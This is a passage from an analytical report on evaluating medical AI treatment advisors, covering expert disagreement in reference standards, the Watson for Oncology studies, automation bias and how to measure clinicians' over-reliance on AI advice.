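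Missing information also causes disagreement. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when it contained no uncertainty. Questions that physicians had tagged as medically uncertain produced no extra splits. Physicians may still disagree about treatment in those cases, because they were grading answers and could all agree that an answer had handled an uncertain question well. Even so, these results are a good reason to complete a case description before concluding that experts disagree about the medicine.

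### What a majority vote hides

Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote, which works well when the disagreements come from slips. If three experts each slip independently in 10% of cases, at least two of them slip in only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. A vote also cancels out opposing leanings, but not leanings that all the voters share.

Suppose instead that the question is open, and 60% of qualified experts would choose treatment A while 40% would choose treatment B. A panel of three will vote for A about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. Enlarging the panel makes the label more predictable, but 40% of experts would still choose B. When the label is A, an advisor that recommends B loses the same mark as one that recommends something dangerous.

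Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives an example from the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the bone marrow, and experienced specialists disagree about which cells count as plasma cells. A majority vote gives every cell a definite label, which hides that some were borderline. For a patient close to the 10% threshold, those cells could decide the diagnosis.

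A test full of questions that experts disagree on is also worse at identifying a good advisor. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who answers at random. For example, if experts split 90 to 10 on a question with two possible answers, a newly recruited expert will match the majority 90% of the time. If they split 50 to 50, the new expert will match the reference answer half the time, the same rate as random guessing.

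Dermatology provides some evidence of this. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, scored an AI system and dermatologists on whether the correct diagnosis was among their top three. On cases in one dataset where the reference panel was unanimous, the dermatologists scored 91.5% and the AI 81.6%. Where all the panel members disagreed, the dermatologists scored 61.6% and the AI 63.0%. In a second dataset, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. A single overall score for the first dataset would have hidden that the AI was clearly worse when the panel agreed.

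### How the choice of labels changes the model

Disagreements between experts also affect the models trained on their labels. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model on the ratings of each of 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. The consultants had all rated the same 60 sets of patient readings from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). When the researchers ran the models on 2,600 records from another database, the average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255.

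Some of the disagreement came from the consultants' tendencies to favor different categories. One consultant had put 10% of the training cases in category E and 3.3% in the middle category, C, while another had put 1.7% in E and 36.7% in C. Their models then assigned 11.2% and 1.5% of the new records to E, respectively. Both consultants were consistent enough for a model to learn their rules well, so careless errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

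The researchers also trained a model on the majority rating of all 11 consultants. It scored 0.254 out of 1 at identifying patients who were about to leave intensive care alive or die there, while a model based only on the consultants whose ratings were easiest to learn scored 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking experts' consistency before taking a vote. This is a sensible way to find careless labeling, but it also favors experts with simple rules, and an expert can be consistently wrong. The test was also harsh, because a model had to rate every patient who was about to leave as A and every patient who was about to die as E, although the consultants had only rated how ill patients were.

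More or better experts can't help when nobody will ever learn the right answer. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines the treatment of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery, families usually agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether the doctors were right. The researchers call this kind of situation "label indeterminacy", meaning that developers could label a case in several ways and have no principled way to choose between them.

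At one American hospital, 1,650 of 2,676 patients had died after doctors withdrew life support. A panel of 38 leading specialists estimated the chance that these patients would have recovered if life support had continued, and 1,428 of the patients had estimates from three specialists each. The researchers then trained ten models, each with a different method of labeling the 1,650 patients.

All ten models performed almost equally well on the patients with known outcomes. Each had a 92% to 93% chance of ranking a patient who recovered above one who did not. For the other patients, the models differed greatly in how often they predicted a recovery chance of 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue life support. The table shows five of the ten models.

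| How the developers labeled patients whose life support doctors withdrew | Share given a recovery chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Left them out of the training data | 30.1% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 23.4% |
| Used all three specialists' estimates | 6.7% |
| Used only the most optimistic specialist's estimate | 0.6% |

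For 323 of these patients (19.6%), at least one model estimated the chance of recovery at 1% or less and at least one other estimated it above 10%. That figure compares the lowest and highest estimates from ten models. The two models that conflicted most often did so for 202 patients, about one in eight. Part of the difference is an artifact. The researchers converted each specialist's range to its upper limit, so "5% to 10%" became 10%, which made the models based on specialists more optimistic. But this conversion can't explain why 74 patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's.

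Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that evaluators score models in the usual way on cases with known answers, then compare the models' predictions on the rest. They also want developers to report how they constructed the labels, why they chose that method and which of its assumptions nobody can verify. For a treatment advisor, cases on which independent experts agree can serve as the cases with known answers. Two advisors might score equally well on those and still give conflicting advice on every disputed case.

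### The blinded comparison in Bangkok

Most studies of Watson for Oncology treated the hospital's own decisions as the right answers, but Suwanvecho and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the hospital was wrong. They studied patients whom Bumrungrad's doctors had treated for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018 without seeing the program's advice. Research staff paired each treatment with one that the program rated "recommended" and set aside the 166 of 313 pairs in which the two treatments were identical. For the other 147, they hid which treatment came from the program, shuffled the pairs and gave them to a panel of the hospital's oncologists, who judged them by consensus.

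| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 |
| Equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the hospital's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the hospital's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The two treatments were identical or equally acceptable in 187 pairs. In another 32, both were acceptable but the panel preferred one, and in 94 at least one was unacceptable. Of those 94, only Watson's option was unacceptable in 47, only the hospital's decision in 19, and both in 28. The panel therefore rejected 75 of Watson's options and 47 of its own hospital's decisions, or 51% and 32% of the pairs it reviewed.

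The program did worse than the doctors. In the 66 pairs with exactly one unacceptable treatment, that treatment was Watson's 47 times and the doctors' 19 times. If the two were equally good and the pairs independent, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in a thousand. When both treatments were acceptable, the panel preferred Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the panel judged Watson's treatment better in 37 pairs (18 + 19), and an ordinary concordance study would have counted many of these against the program.

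The paper reports that the panel found 70% of Watson's options acceptable, counting those identical to the hospital's treatment. That figure leaves out the 19 pairs in which only the hospital's treatment was unacceptable. With those included, Watson's rate is 76% (238 of 313) and the hospital's is 85% (266 of 313).

Since "acceptable" meant compliant with Bumrungrad's practice, a well-supported treatment could fail because the Bangkok hospital's doctors did not use it. The panel's notes on a few cases show that its reasons varied. It rejected one of Watson's chemotherapy combinations as too toxic for a 75-year-old, an objection that doctors elsewhere might share. For another patient, it preferred Watson's drug because it was more affordable, which depends on local prices. The researchers did not collect reasons systematically, so nobody can count how many rejections would hold in another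 country. Blinding also could not stop panelists from recognizing their own hospital's usual regimens.

Treatment had also changed by the time the panel made its judgments in 2019. For one patient with rectal cancer, the panel rejected both treatments as out of date. Some of the 47 rejected hospital decisions may therefore have been good when the doctors made them.

The panel never reviewed the 166 cases in which Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment, so the study could not detect mistakes they shared. If 10% of those treatments were unacceptable, the totals of unacceptable treatments would rise by about 17 each, to 92 for Watson and 64 for the hospital. As at Manipal, it would have helped to have the panel rate a random sample of the matching cases, one treatment at a time.

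IBM funded the study and employed several of its authors, although the hospital's staff designed it and collected the data. Some of the researchers' choices favored the program. They included only cases for which its recommended treatments were available in Thailand, and they counted the hospital's treatment as identical to the program's if it matched any of the program's recommended options. The results still do not reflect well on IBM. The abstract presents them more favorably, concluding that the program's options are "generally consistent with recommendations from oncologists outside the US", although every oncologist in the study came from one hospital.

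### Reference standards that allow for disagreement

The Bangkok panel gave a single consensus verdict on each pair, so its results don't show how often another panel would have agreed. An audit described by Abou Mrad and colleagues did measure agreement between experts. An AI system checked transcripts from 124 urology appointments and flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists then reviewed the flags, working from identical transcripts and guidelines. Their agreement about which flags mattered was only slight to fair, so the system's measured accuracy depended on whose judgments served as the reference standard. For example, if one reviewer accepted 60 of 100 flags and another accepted 30, the system's precision would be 60% by the first reviewer's judgments and 30% by the second's.

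A reviewer's instructions can matter as much as the choice of reviewer. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. Changing only the AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026), a policy proposal from members of the urology audit's team, recommends a second independent reviewer and formal adjudication when reviewers disagree. It would also let reviewers answer "indeterminate" when a transcript contains too little information, and would not count a justified departure from a guideline as an error. These rules would remove many slips and some false disagreements. But adjudication should not force a single answer to an open question. Abou Mrad and colleagues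 make this distinction for AI-written notes. Reviewers should settle whether a note kept an emergency instruction, because that question has one right answer. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether the note is complete enough, so the evaluator should keep their differing answers.

To keep such answers when testing a treatment advisor, an evaluator needs several independent panels, preferably from hospitals with different traditions. The panels should answer before they see the advisor's suggestion, which might influence them. A tumor board counts as one opinion whatever its size, because its members discuss the case together and, as in the sarcoma study, may share the same local view. Three panels are a bare minimum. If experts overall are split 60 to 40, three panels will still agree by chance 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). With six panels, this falls to 5%.

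The evaluator can then accept a set of answers instead of one. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, offers some support for this. Clinicians who re-reviewed cases endorsed the reference panel's reading in their written reasons as one defensible interpretation, not as the only correct one.

Another option is to record the distribution of answers, for example 60% for treatment A and 40% for B. An advisor that names one treatment earns credit equal to the share of panels that chose it. If the advisor also gives weights to its options, the evaluator can measure how far they are from the panels':

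distance = ½ × the sum, over all options, of |advisor's weight − panels' share|.

An advisor that gives A 60% and B 40% has a distance of 0, and one that gives A 100% has a distance of 0.4. Gitau recommends training on such distributions, known as soft labels, so that a model can learn which cases are borderline.

The choice among these standards can change which advisor scores higher. In a hypothetical test of 100 cases, panels at three hospitals agree on 70. On the other 30, hospitals 1 and 2 choose one treatment and hospital 3 chooses another. Advisor X gives the agreed answer in 68 of the 70 cases. In the 30 disputed cases, it matches hospitals 1 and 2 in 12, hospital 3 in 15 and neither choice in 3. Advisor Y gives the agreed answer in 60 of the 70 cases. In the disputed cases, it matches hospitals 1 and 2 in 26, hospital 3 in 2 and neither choice in 2.

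| Reference standard | Advisor X | Advisor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (or hospital 1 or 2 alone) | 80% | 86% |
| Hospital 3 alone | 83% | 62% |
| Any panel's answer | 95% | 88% |
| Credit by share of panels | 81% | 78% |
| Agreed cases only | 97% | 86% |

Y scores higher than X under majority voting, but it makes five times as many errors on questions where all three panels agree. Y's lead comes entirely from siding with hospitals 1 and 2 on disputed questions, as one would expect if its developers had trained it at either hospital. An evaluator who used only hospital 1's panel would have ranked Y first and couldn't have known that X did better where all three agreed.

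No overall score can establish which advisor is better, because each score depends on how the evaluator treats the 30 disputed cases. The evaluator should report the agreed and disputed cases separately and state which conclusions hold under every defensible standard. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for both in reports on AI judges. In this example, X is better on the agreed cases, and the ranking on the disputed cases depends on whose practice the buyer wants to follow.

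An evaluator who includes extra disputed cases to learn more about them must correct for this in any overall score. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* weights each kind of case by its share of the full collection divided by its share of the test. If disputed cases are 30% of ordinary work but 60% of the test, each disputed case gets a weight of 0.5.

Experts who disagree about how good an answer is may still agree about which system is better, so a ranking can be trustworthy even when the scores behind it are not. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of simulated AI doctors, two physicians and an automatic scorer graded the same 80 outputs. The physicians gave the same five-level diagnosis grade only 71% of the time, but all three scorers agreed on which condition did better in 21 of 24 comparisons.

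The evaluator can also vary how detailed the answer categories are. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that classified Martian terrain into 14 types with 74% accuracy, and a retrained one that reached 92% with five types. The right set of types depends on which differences matter to the people choosing a landing site. For a cancer patient, the brand of a drug may not matter, but the order of surgery and radiation does. The evaluator should decide which differences matter before seeing the results.

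### The risk of excusing bad advice

Accepting many answers could make it too easy for an advisor to pass. In the sarcoma study, no plan for the man with the tumor behind his knee had the support of more than two of the 21 boards, so the boards must have proposed at least 11 different plans. If the evaluator accepted them all, an advisor could hardly fail. Some of those plans were probably worse than others, and Roohani and colleagues think the centers should reduce the variation.

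Disagreement alone doesn't make every answer defensible. In 28 of the Bangkok pairs, the program and the doctors chose different treatments and the panel rejected both. An evaluator should therefore accept an answer only if someone can state the evidence for it and the kind of patient it suits, and if at least one panel besides its proposer accepts that argument. The evaluator should remove any answer that depends on a misread scan or a superseded trial, however many experts gave it. The evaluator should also finalize the set of acceptable answers before seeing the advisor's, since almost any recommendation is easy to justify afterward.

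Even a carefully chosen set of acceptable answers can be lenient, so the report should give the set's size and the score from choosing randomly among the usual treatments. If random choice passes 80% of the disputed cases, an advisor's 85% is unimpressive. The report should also count dangerous recommendations separately, such as a drug that the patient's kidneys can't tolerate, so that success on other cases can't offset them.

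The set of defensible answers may also shrink when the evaluator adds facts about the patient. Radiation and tablets alone are both defensible for the invented woman in her seventies until she says she can't face daily travel. An advisor that still recommends radiation without addressing her objection should fail, even though half the experts chose radiation before they knew this. When the question remains open, an advisor that presents one defensible treatment as the only choice has misinformed the doctor. For each disputed case, the evaluator can check whether the advice mentions the alternative and what would favor it.

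## Telling automation bias from useful advice

An advisor that presents one defensible treatment as the only choice will rarely mislead a specialist who knows the alternatives, but a doctor who has never heard of them may accept the advice. The effect of advice on patients therefore depends on its users as well as its quality, and a test that scores only the advisor's answers can't measure how doctors use those answers.

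A doctor who follows wrong advice shows automation bias only if their own judgment or the available evidence should have led them to reject it. Suppose a doctor chooses the right treatment for 70% of patients and an advisor does so for 90%, and nothing about a case indicates which of them is mistaken. The doctor's best policy is then to follow the advisor every time, even though this leads to a wrong treatment for one patient in ten. Following the advisor becomes automation bias when the doctor overlooks a sign that a particular recommendation is wrong, such as a kidney test that rules out the drug.

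Automation bias and useful advice can look the same from the outside. At Gachon Gil, patients sat with five doctors in a "Watson center", where a screen displayed the program's advice. Uhn Lee, who ran the program there, told Scientific American that it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to keep pushing for a different treatment against the survival rates on the screen. Lee saw this as a benefit because it let junior doctors challenge their elders. It was a benefit when the senior doctor was wrong, but a senior doctor with a good reason to reject the New York experts' preference would have felt the same pressure.

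### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Researchers call it an error of commission when a user accepts a bad suggestion, such as when a doctor gives a harmful drug because an advisor recommended it. An error of omission occurs when a user overlooks a problem that the system failed to flag. For example, a doctor might skip the usual check for interactions between a new drug and the patient's other tablets because the advisor gave no warning.

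*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined automation bias and useful advice in breast screening. Ten British readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%. On the tool's false alarms, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

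The improvement on false alarms is surprising. The tool gave each mark a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, and two did with it. However, all the readers worked without the tool first. If they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the tool showed. Giving half of them the tool in the first round would have revealed this.

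The readers also made fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers (0.44 instead of 0.47). The difference is small, but it fits an older explanation. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from studies in aviation, medicine and the military that people over-rely on automation because of how they allocate attention (cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). Evaluators should therefore count missing warnings separately, because a missing warning leaves nothing on the screen for a doctor to question.

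### Two rates of switching

To measure reliance, an evaluator needs to know what users would have decided alone. Each user should record an answer, see the advice, and then record a final answer. Two rates summarize what happens when the user and the advisor disagree and one of them is right:

- the rate of helpful switching, which is the share of users who adopt right advice after a wrong first answer
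- the rate of harmful switching, which is the share who abandon a right first answer after wrong advice.

Either rate is misleading on its own, because a doctor who always follows the advisor scores 100% on both and one who always ignores it scores 0% on both.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for both rates. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical literature, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions.

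| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (98.7%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The rate of helpful switching was 64.3%, and the rate of harmful switching was 35.4% (17 of 48). Let p be the share of all decisions in which only the advice was right, and q the share in which only the user was. If g is the rate of helpful switching and h the rate of harmful switching, then

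change in accuracy ≈ g × p − h × q.

For CORA this gives 0.643 × 0.232 − 0.354 × 0.065 = 0.126, a gain of 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8 points, because in six decisions physicians abandoned a right answer even though CORA agreed with it. If p and q had been swapped, physicians with the same habits would have lost about 4 points. Whether a given level of reliance helps or harms therefore depends on how often the advice is right when the user is wrong.

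CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had followed it every time, but they would have been wrong in all 48 cases in which only they were right. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were discriminating, because indiscriminate deference would have pushed harmful switching toward 100%. The physicians were discriminating on average, but much less so when CORA's citations looked convincing. They had rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When they had the right answer and CORA's advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where they saw support.

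The numbers are small, and a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have rated its sources more favorably. But Watson for Oncology's users faced the same risk. A doctor who knew less about breast cancer than Taewoo Kang might have taken the mismatched taxane study as support.

Switching rates don't capture the harm advice can do by reinforcing a mistake. In the 44 decisions where both the physician's first answer and CORA's were wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer. Some might have corrected themselves on a second look without CORA, but the study didn't include that comparison. Switching rates also leave out benefits that don't change a decision. Lee, for example, valued the packets of treatment options and articles that Watson produced for patients. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance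 and accuracy often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

### Non-specialists with Watson in New Jersey

McNamara and colleagues tested whether Watson for Oncology helped doctors treat a cancer outside their specialty. Besides the three breast cancer specialists, they recruited ten oncologists at the same New Jersey hospital, four who mainly treated other solid tumors and six who treated blood cancers. Each doctor chose treatments for between 25 and 50 of the 88 breast cancer cases, then saw the program's options and chose again. The display also showed treatments and survival rates for similar patients, from a database run by the company Cota. The table shows how often the doctors chose a treatment that Watson rated "recommended" or "for consideration".

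| Doctors | Judgments | Before seeing Watson | After seeing Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 78 | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Other solid-tumor oncologists | 105 | 75.2% | 91.4% |
| Blood cancer specialists | 234 | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| All ten non-specialists | 339 | 75.5% | 95.3% |

The paper, whose authors include employees of IBM and Cota, concludes that Watson "was able to improve treatment decisions among breast cancer novices". This reasoning is circular, because the study defined a good decision as one that Watson rated acceptable. Any switch from a treatment Watson rejected to one it accepted counted as an improvement, even if the first choice was better. A program that gave poor advice would have produced the same result if users followed it.

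One case was a 77-year-old woman with a small, hormone-sensitive cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. Watson recommended a three-drug chemotherapy. Two of the specialists chose hormone treatment, which Watson rated "not recommended". If a blood cancer specialist had also chosen hormone treatment at first and then switched to chemotherapy, the switch would have raised the study's measure of success. Doctors at the hospital had already noticed during pilot testing that Watson treated older women more aggressively than they did.

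Many of the switches were probably improvements. The specialists ended up accepting Watson's options in 88.5% of cases, so a non-specialist who moved toward those options was usually moving toward the specialists too. If 88.5% was about the right level of agreement, the first 13 points of the non-specialists' rise brought them up to it, and the last 7 took them past it, as over-reliance would. In 339 judgments, the non-specialists ended with 16 treatments that Watson rejected. At the specialists' rate, they would have ended with about 39.

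This doesn't prove over-reliance. The doctors saw different selections of cases, and seven cases caused most of the specialists' disagreements with the program, so doctors who saw few of those seven would agree with it more often. The judgments were also clustered by doctor, with only three specialists making all 78 of theirs. The paper reports P = .03 for the difference in final agreement but describes no adjustment for clustering. If 5% of the variation comes from lasting differences between doctors, the true gap could be anywhere from specialists agreeing about 4 points more to non-specialists agreeing about 18 points more. The unaided scores may also be too low, because the doctors had less time to research each case than they would in practice.

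The researchers could have used a better reference standard, the treatments the specialists chose for many of the same cases before seeing Watson's advice. Scoring each non-specialist's first and final answers against those choices would have given both switching rates. The specialists' choices would still have been one hospital's opinion, partly that of a former Memorial Sloan Kettering doctor, but not Watson's own.

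### Experiments with planted errors

When advice is usually right, evaluators rarely see how users respond to wrong advice, so researchers plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

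| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. That group's accuracy was 37 points higher after right suggestions than after wrong ones, but this gap overstates the harm because it also includes any benefit from the right suggestions. The radiologists rated no mammograms unaided, so the study can't separate the two effects. If they would have scored 70% alone, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and right ones raised it by about 12. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the system was simulated, so the study measured responses to supposed AI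 advice rather than to a product in use.

Another 2023 trial, led by Sarah Jabbour, did include unaided cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that each had two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six used predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, AI advice would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth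 of it came from biased models.

This trial is the most relevant to an advisor trained at a single hospital, because the planted errors followed a rule instead of occurring at random. Watson's tendency not to recommend oxaliplatin for patients over 70 also followed a rule based on age, though that rule may have been sound. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Some of these maps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, yet seeing them didn't protect the clinicians from the biased predictions.

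*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half the physicians received the original suggestions, and the rest received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

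The physicians with error-free advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice in 76.1%. The groups' scores for diagnostic reasoning differed by 14 points after adjustment. Since the flawed advice had errors in only half the cases, the difference on those cases was probably about twice as large. But the paper's conclusion that automation bias caused the whole loss goes too far, because on those three cases the second group received bad advice and also lacked the good advice that the first group had. Only a third group without ChatGPT could have separated the two effects.

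Planted errors seem to mislead people more often than natural ones, though the studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison. In a Milan study reported by AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists used a system whose errors were natural. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 of those 120 (10%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. However, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system is nearly always right. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in Kenyan clinics using a language-model advisor in routine care, 67 of the advisor's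 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final patient record.

Planted-error experiments are therefore better for comparing groups of users, or ways of presenting advice, than for predicting how often mistakes will occur in practice.

### Labels that the AI has influenced

Over-reliance also damages evaluation data. If the people who label cases can see an AI system's suggestions, some of its errors will end up in the labels, and a later test will score those errors as correct.

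Suppose an advisor is right in 80 of 100 cases. Experts would label all 100 correctly on their own, but they see the advice first and follow it in 7 of the 20 cases where it is wrong. The advisor then scores 87% against their labels. A rival that is also right in 80 cases, but makes its mistakes on different ones, is marked wrong on those 7 and scores 73%. The test would show a 14-point gap between two equally accurate advisors. Training a new model on these labels would also teach it the first advisor's 7 mistakes.

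Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of labels can matter. Their annotators were 51 Hungarian high-school students, chosen because developers sometimes use cheap non-expert labelers with AI help. The students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with AI and once without, at least 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, they recorded a diagnosis, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers deliberately used a mediocre model, trained on other images from the same public dataset, that matched the dataset's labels on 35 of the 50 images.

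AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public labels. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images without seeing the public labels or the predictions. This panel found 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. By the public labels, students changed 184 answers from wrong to right after seeing the prediction, and 59 from right to wrong. By the panel's grades on those 27 images, they changed 61 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

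Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images, which the panel couldn't settle. On these, the model steered students toward the public dataset's answer. An advisor trained at one hospital would likewise look most helpful on contested cases if that hospital also supplied the test answers. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the same students' reliance looked different under the two expert standards. They don't claim that their panel was right and the public labels wrong. The panel's members often disagreed (their kappa was 0.18 on the full grading scale), and they may just have graded more severely.

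Hospitals can create the same problem without labeling anything. Once doctors have an advisor, their recorded choices partly reflect its advice, so its concordance with those choices rises as they defer to it more. The hospital in Mongolia that followed Watson nearly 100% of the time would have had a higher agreement rate than Manipal. A system like HemaGuide, which consults past tumor board decisions, could begin to copy its own earlier advice if the hospital added decisions made with its help to those records. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend recording the source of every training label and having auditors who haven't seen the AI's output review a random sample of cases, including some where the AI and the clinicians agreed.

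### A test for over-reliance

A sound test starts with a reference standard that the advisor has not influenced, such as the answers of several independent panels. The evaluator then separates the cases that have a clear answer from those that don't.

For each clear case, the evaluator prepares three versions, one with right advice, one with wrong advice and one with none, and randomly assigns each doctor one of them. Every doctor records a first decision, then reviews the case again with the assigned advice or without any. Different doctors see different versions of the same case, so its difficulty can't explain differences in results between versions. The version without advice shows how many errors doctors correct just by looking again, which neither the ChatGPT trial nor the CORA study could measure.

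Some of the wrong advice should reflect the source institution's known habits. If the institution usually gives chemotherapy and radiation together, the test might include a patient too frail for both, with advice to give both anyway. Other cases should contain equally serious errors unrelated to any of these habits. If doctors catch the unrelated errors but miss the ones that follow a habit, they have probably absorbed that habit or already shared it. The errors should appear only in invented or past cases, and the evaluator should tell the doctors about them afterward.

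In open cases, both treatments are defensible, so following the advice is not a mistake and evaluators need a different measure. They can randomly assign doctors to receive advice for treatment A or treatment B on the same patient, with the same evidence. Suppose 80% choose A when the advisor recommends A, and 30% choose A when it recommends B. The advice has moved the share choosing A by 50 percentage points. An advisor with that much influence could spread one hospital's preferences without anyone making an identifiable error.

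Planting errors also reduces the number of decisions the test needs. Estimating a harmful switching rate of about 35% to within 10 percentage points takes about 87 independent decisions in which the user starts out right and the advice is wrong. Only 6.5% of decisions in the CORA study fit that description, so a similar study would need about 1,340 decisions. If a quarter of the advice is wrong and users are initially right in 80% of those cases, about 440 decisions are enough, though clustering raises both totals.

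Asking doctors to decide before they see the advice may make them more reluctant to change their minds. If they will see the advice first in practice, the test should include a group that sees it first. In the Hungarian study, at least, the extra step did not affect the first answers, which matched the public labels 60.4% of the time in both sessions.

### Countermeasures and their costs

A countermeasure can reduce harmful switching and still leave patients worse off. If it made the physicians in the CORA study half as likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, their gain would fall from about 12.6 points to 6.3. Doctors already ignore some good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which GPT-4 performed strongly alone, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. A good countermeasure has to make users better at telling good advice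 from bad.

The most direct option is to require a decision before the advice appears. In a randomized experiment, this made trainee teachers less susceptible to misleading advice (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). Evidence from medicine is less direct. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI as either a first or a second opinion than with conventional resources. Physicians can therefore wait for the advice and still benefit from it, but the trial doesn't show that waiting protects against errors. Physicians in the CORA study recorded their own answers first and still abandoned a third of the correct ones that CORA contradicted. The step also takes time, and a busy doctor may enter a token answer to get past it.

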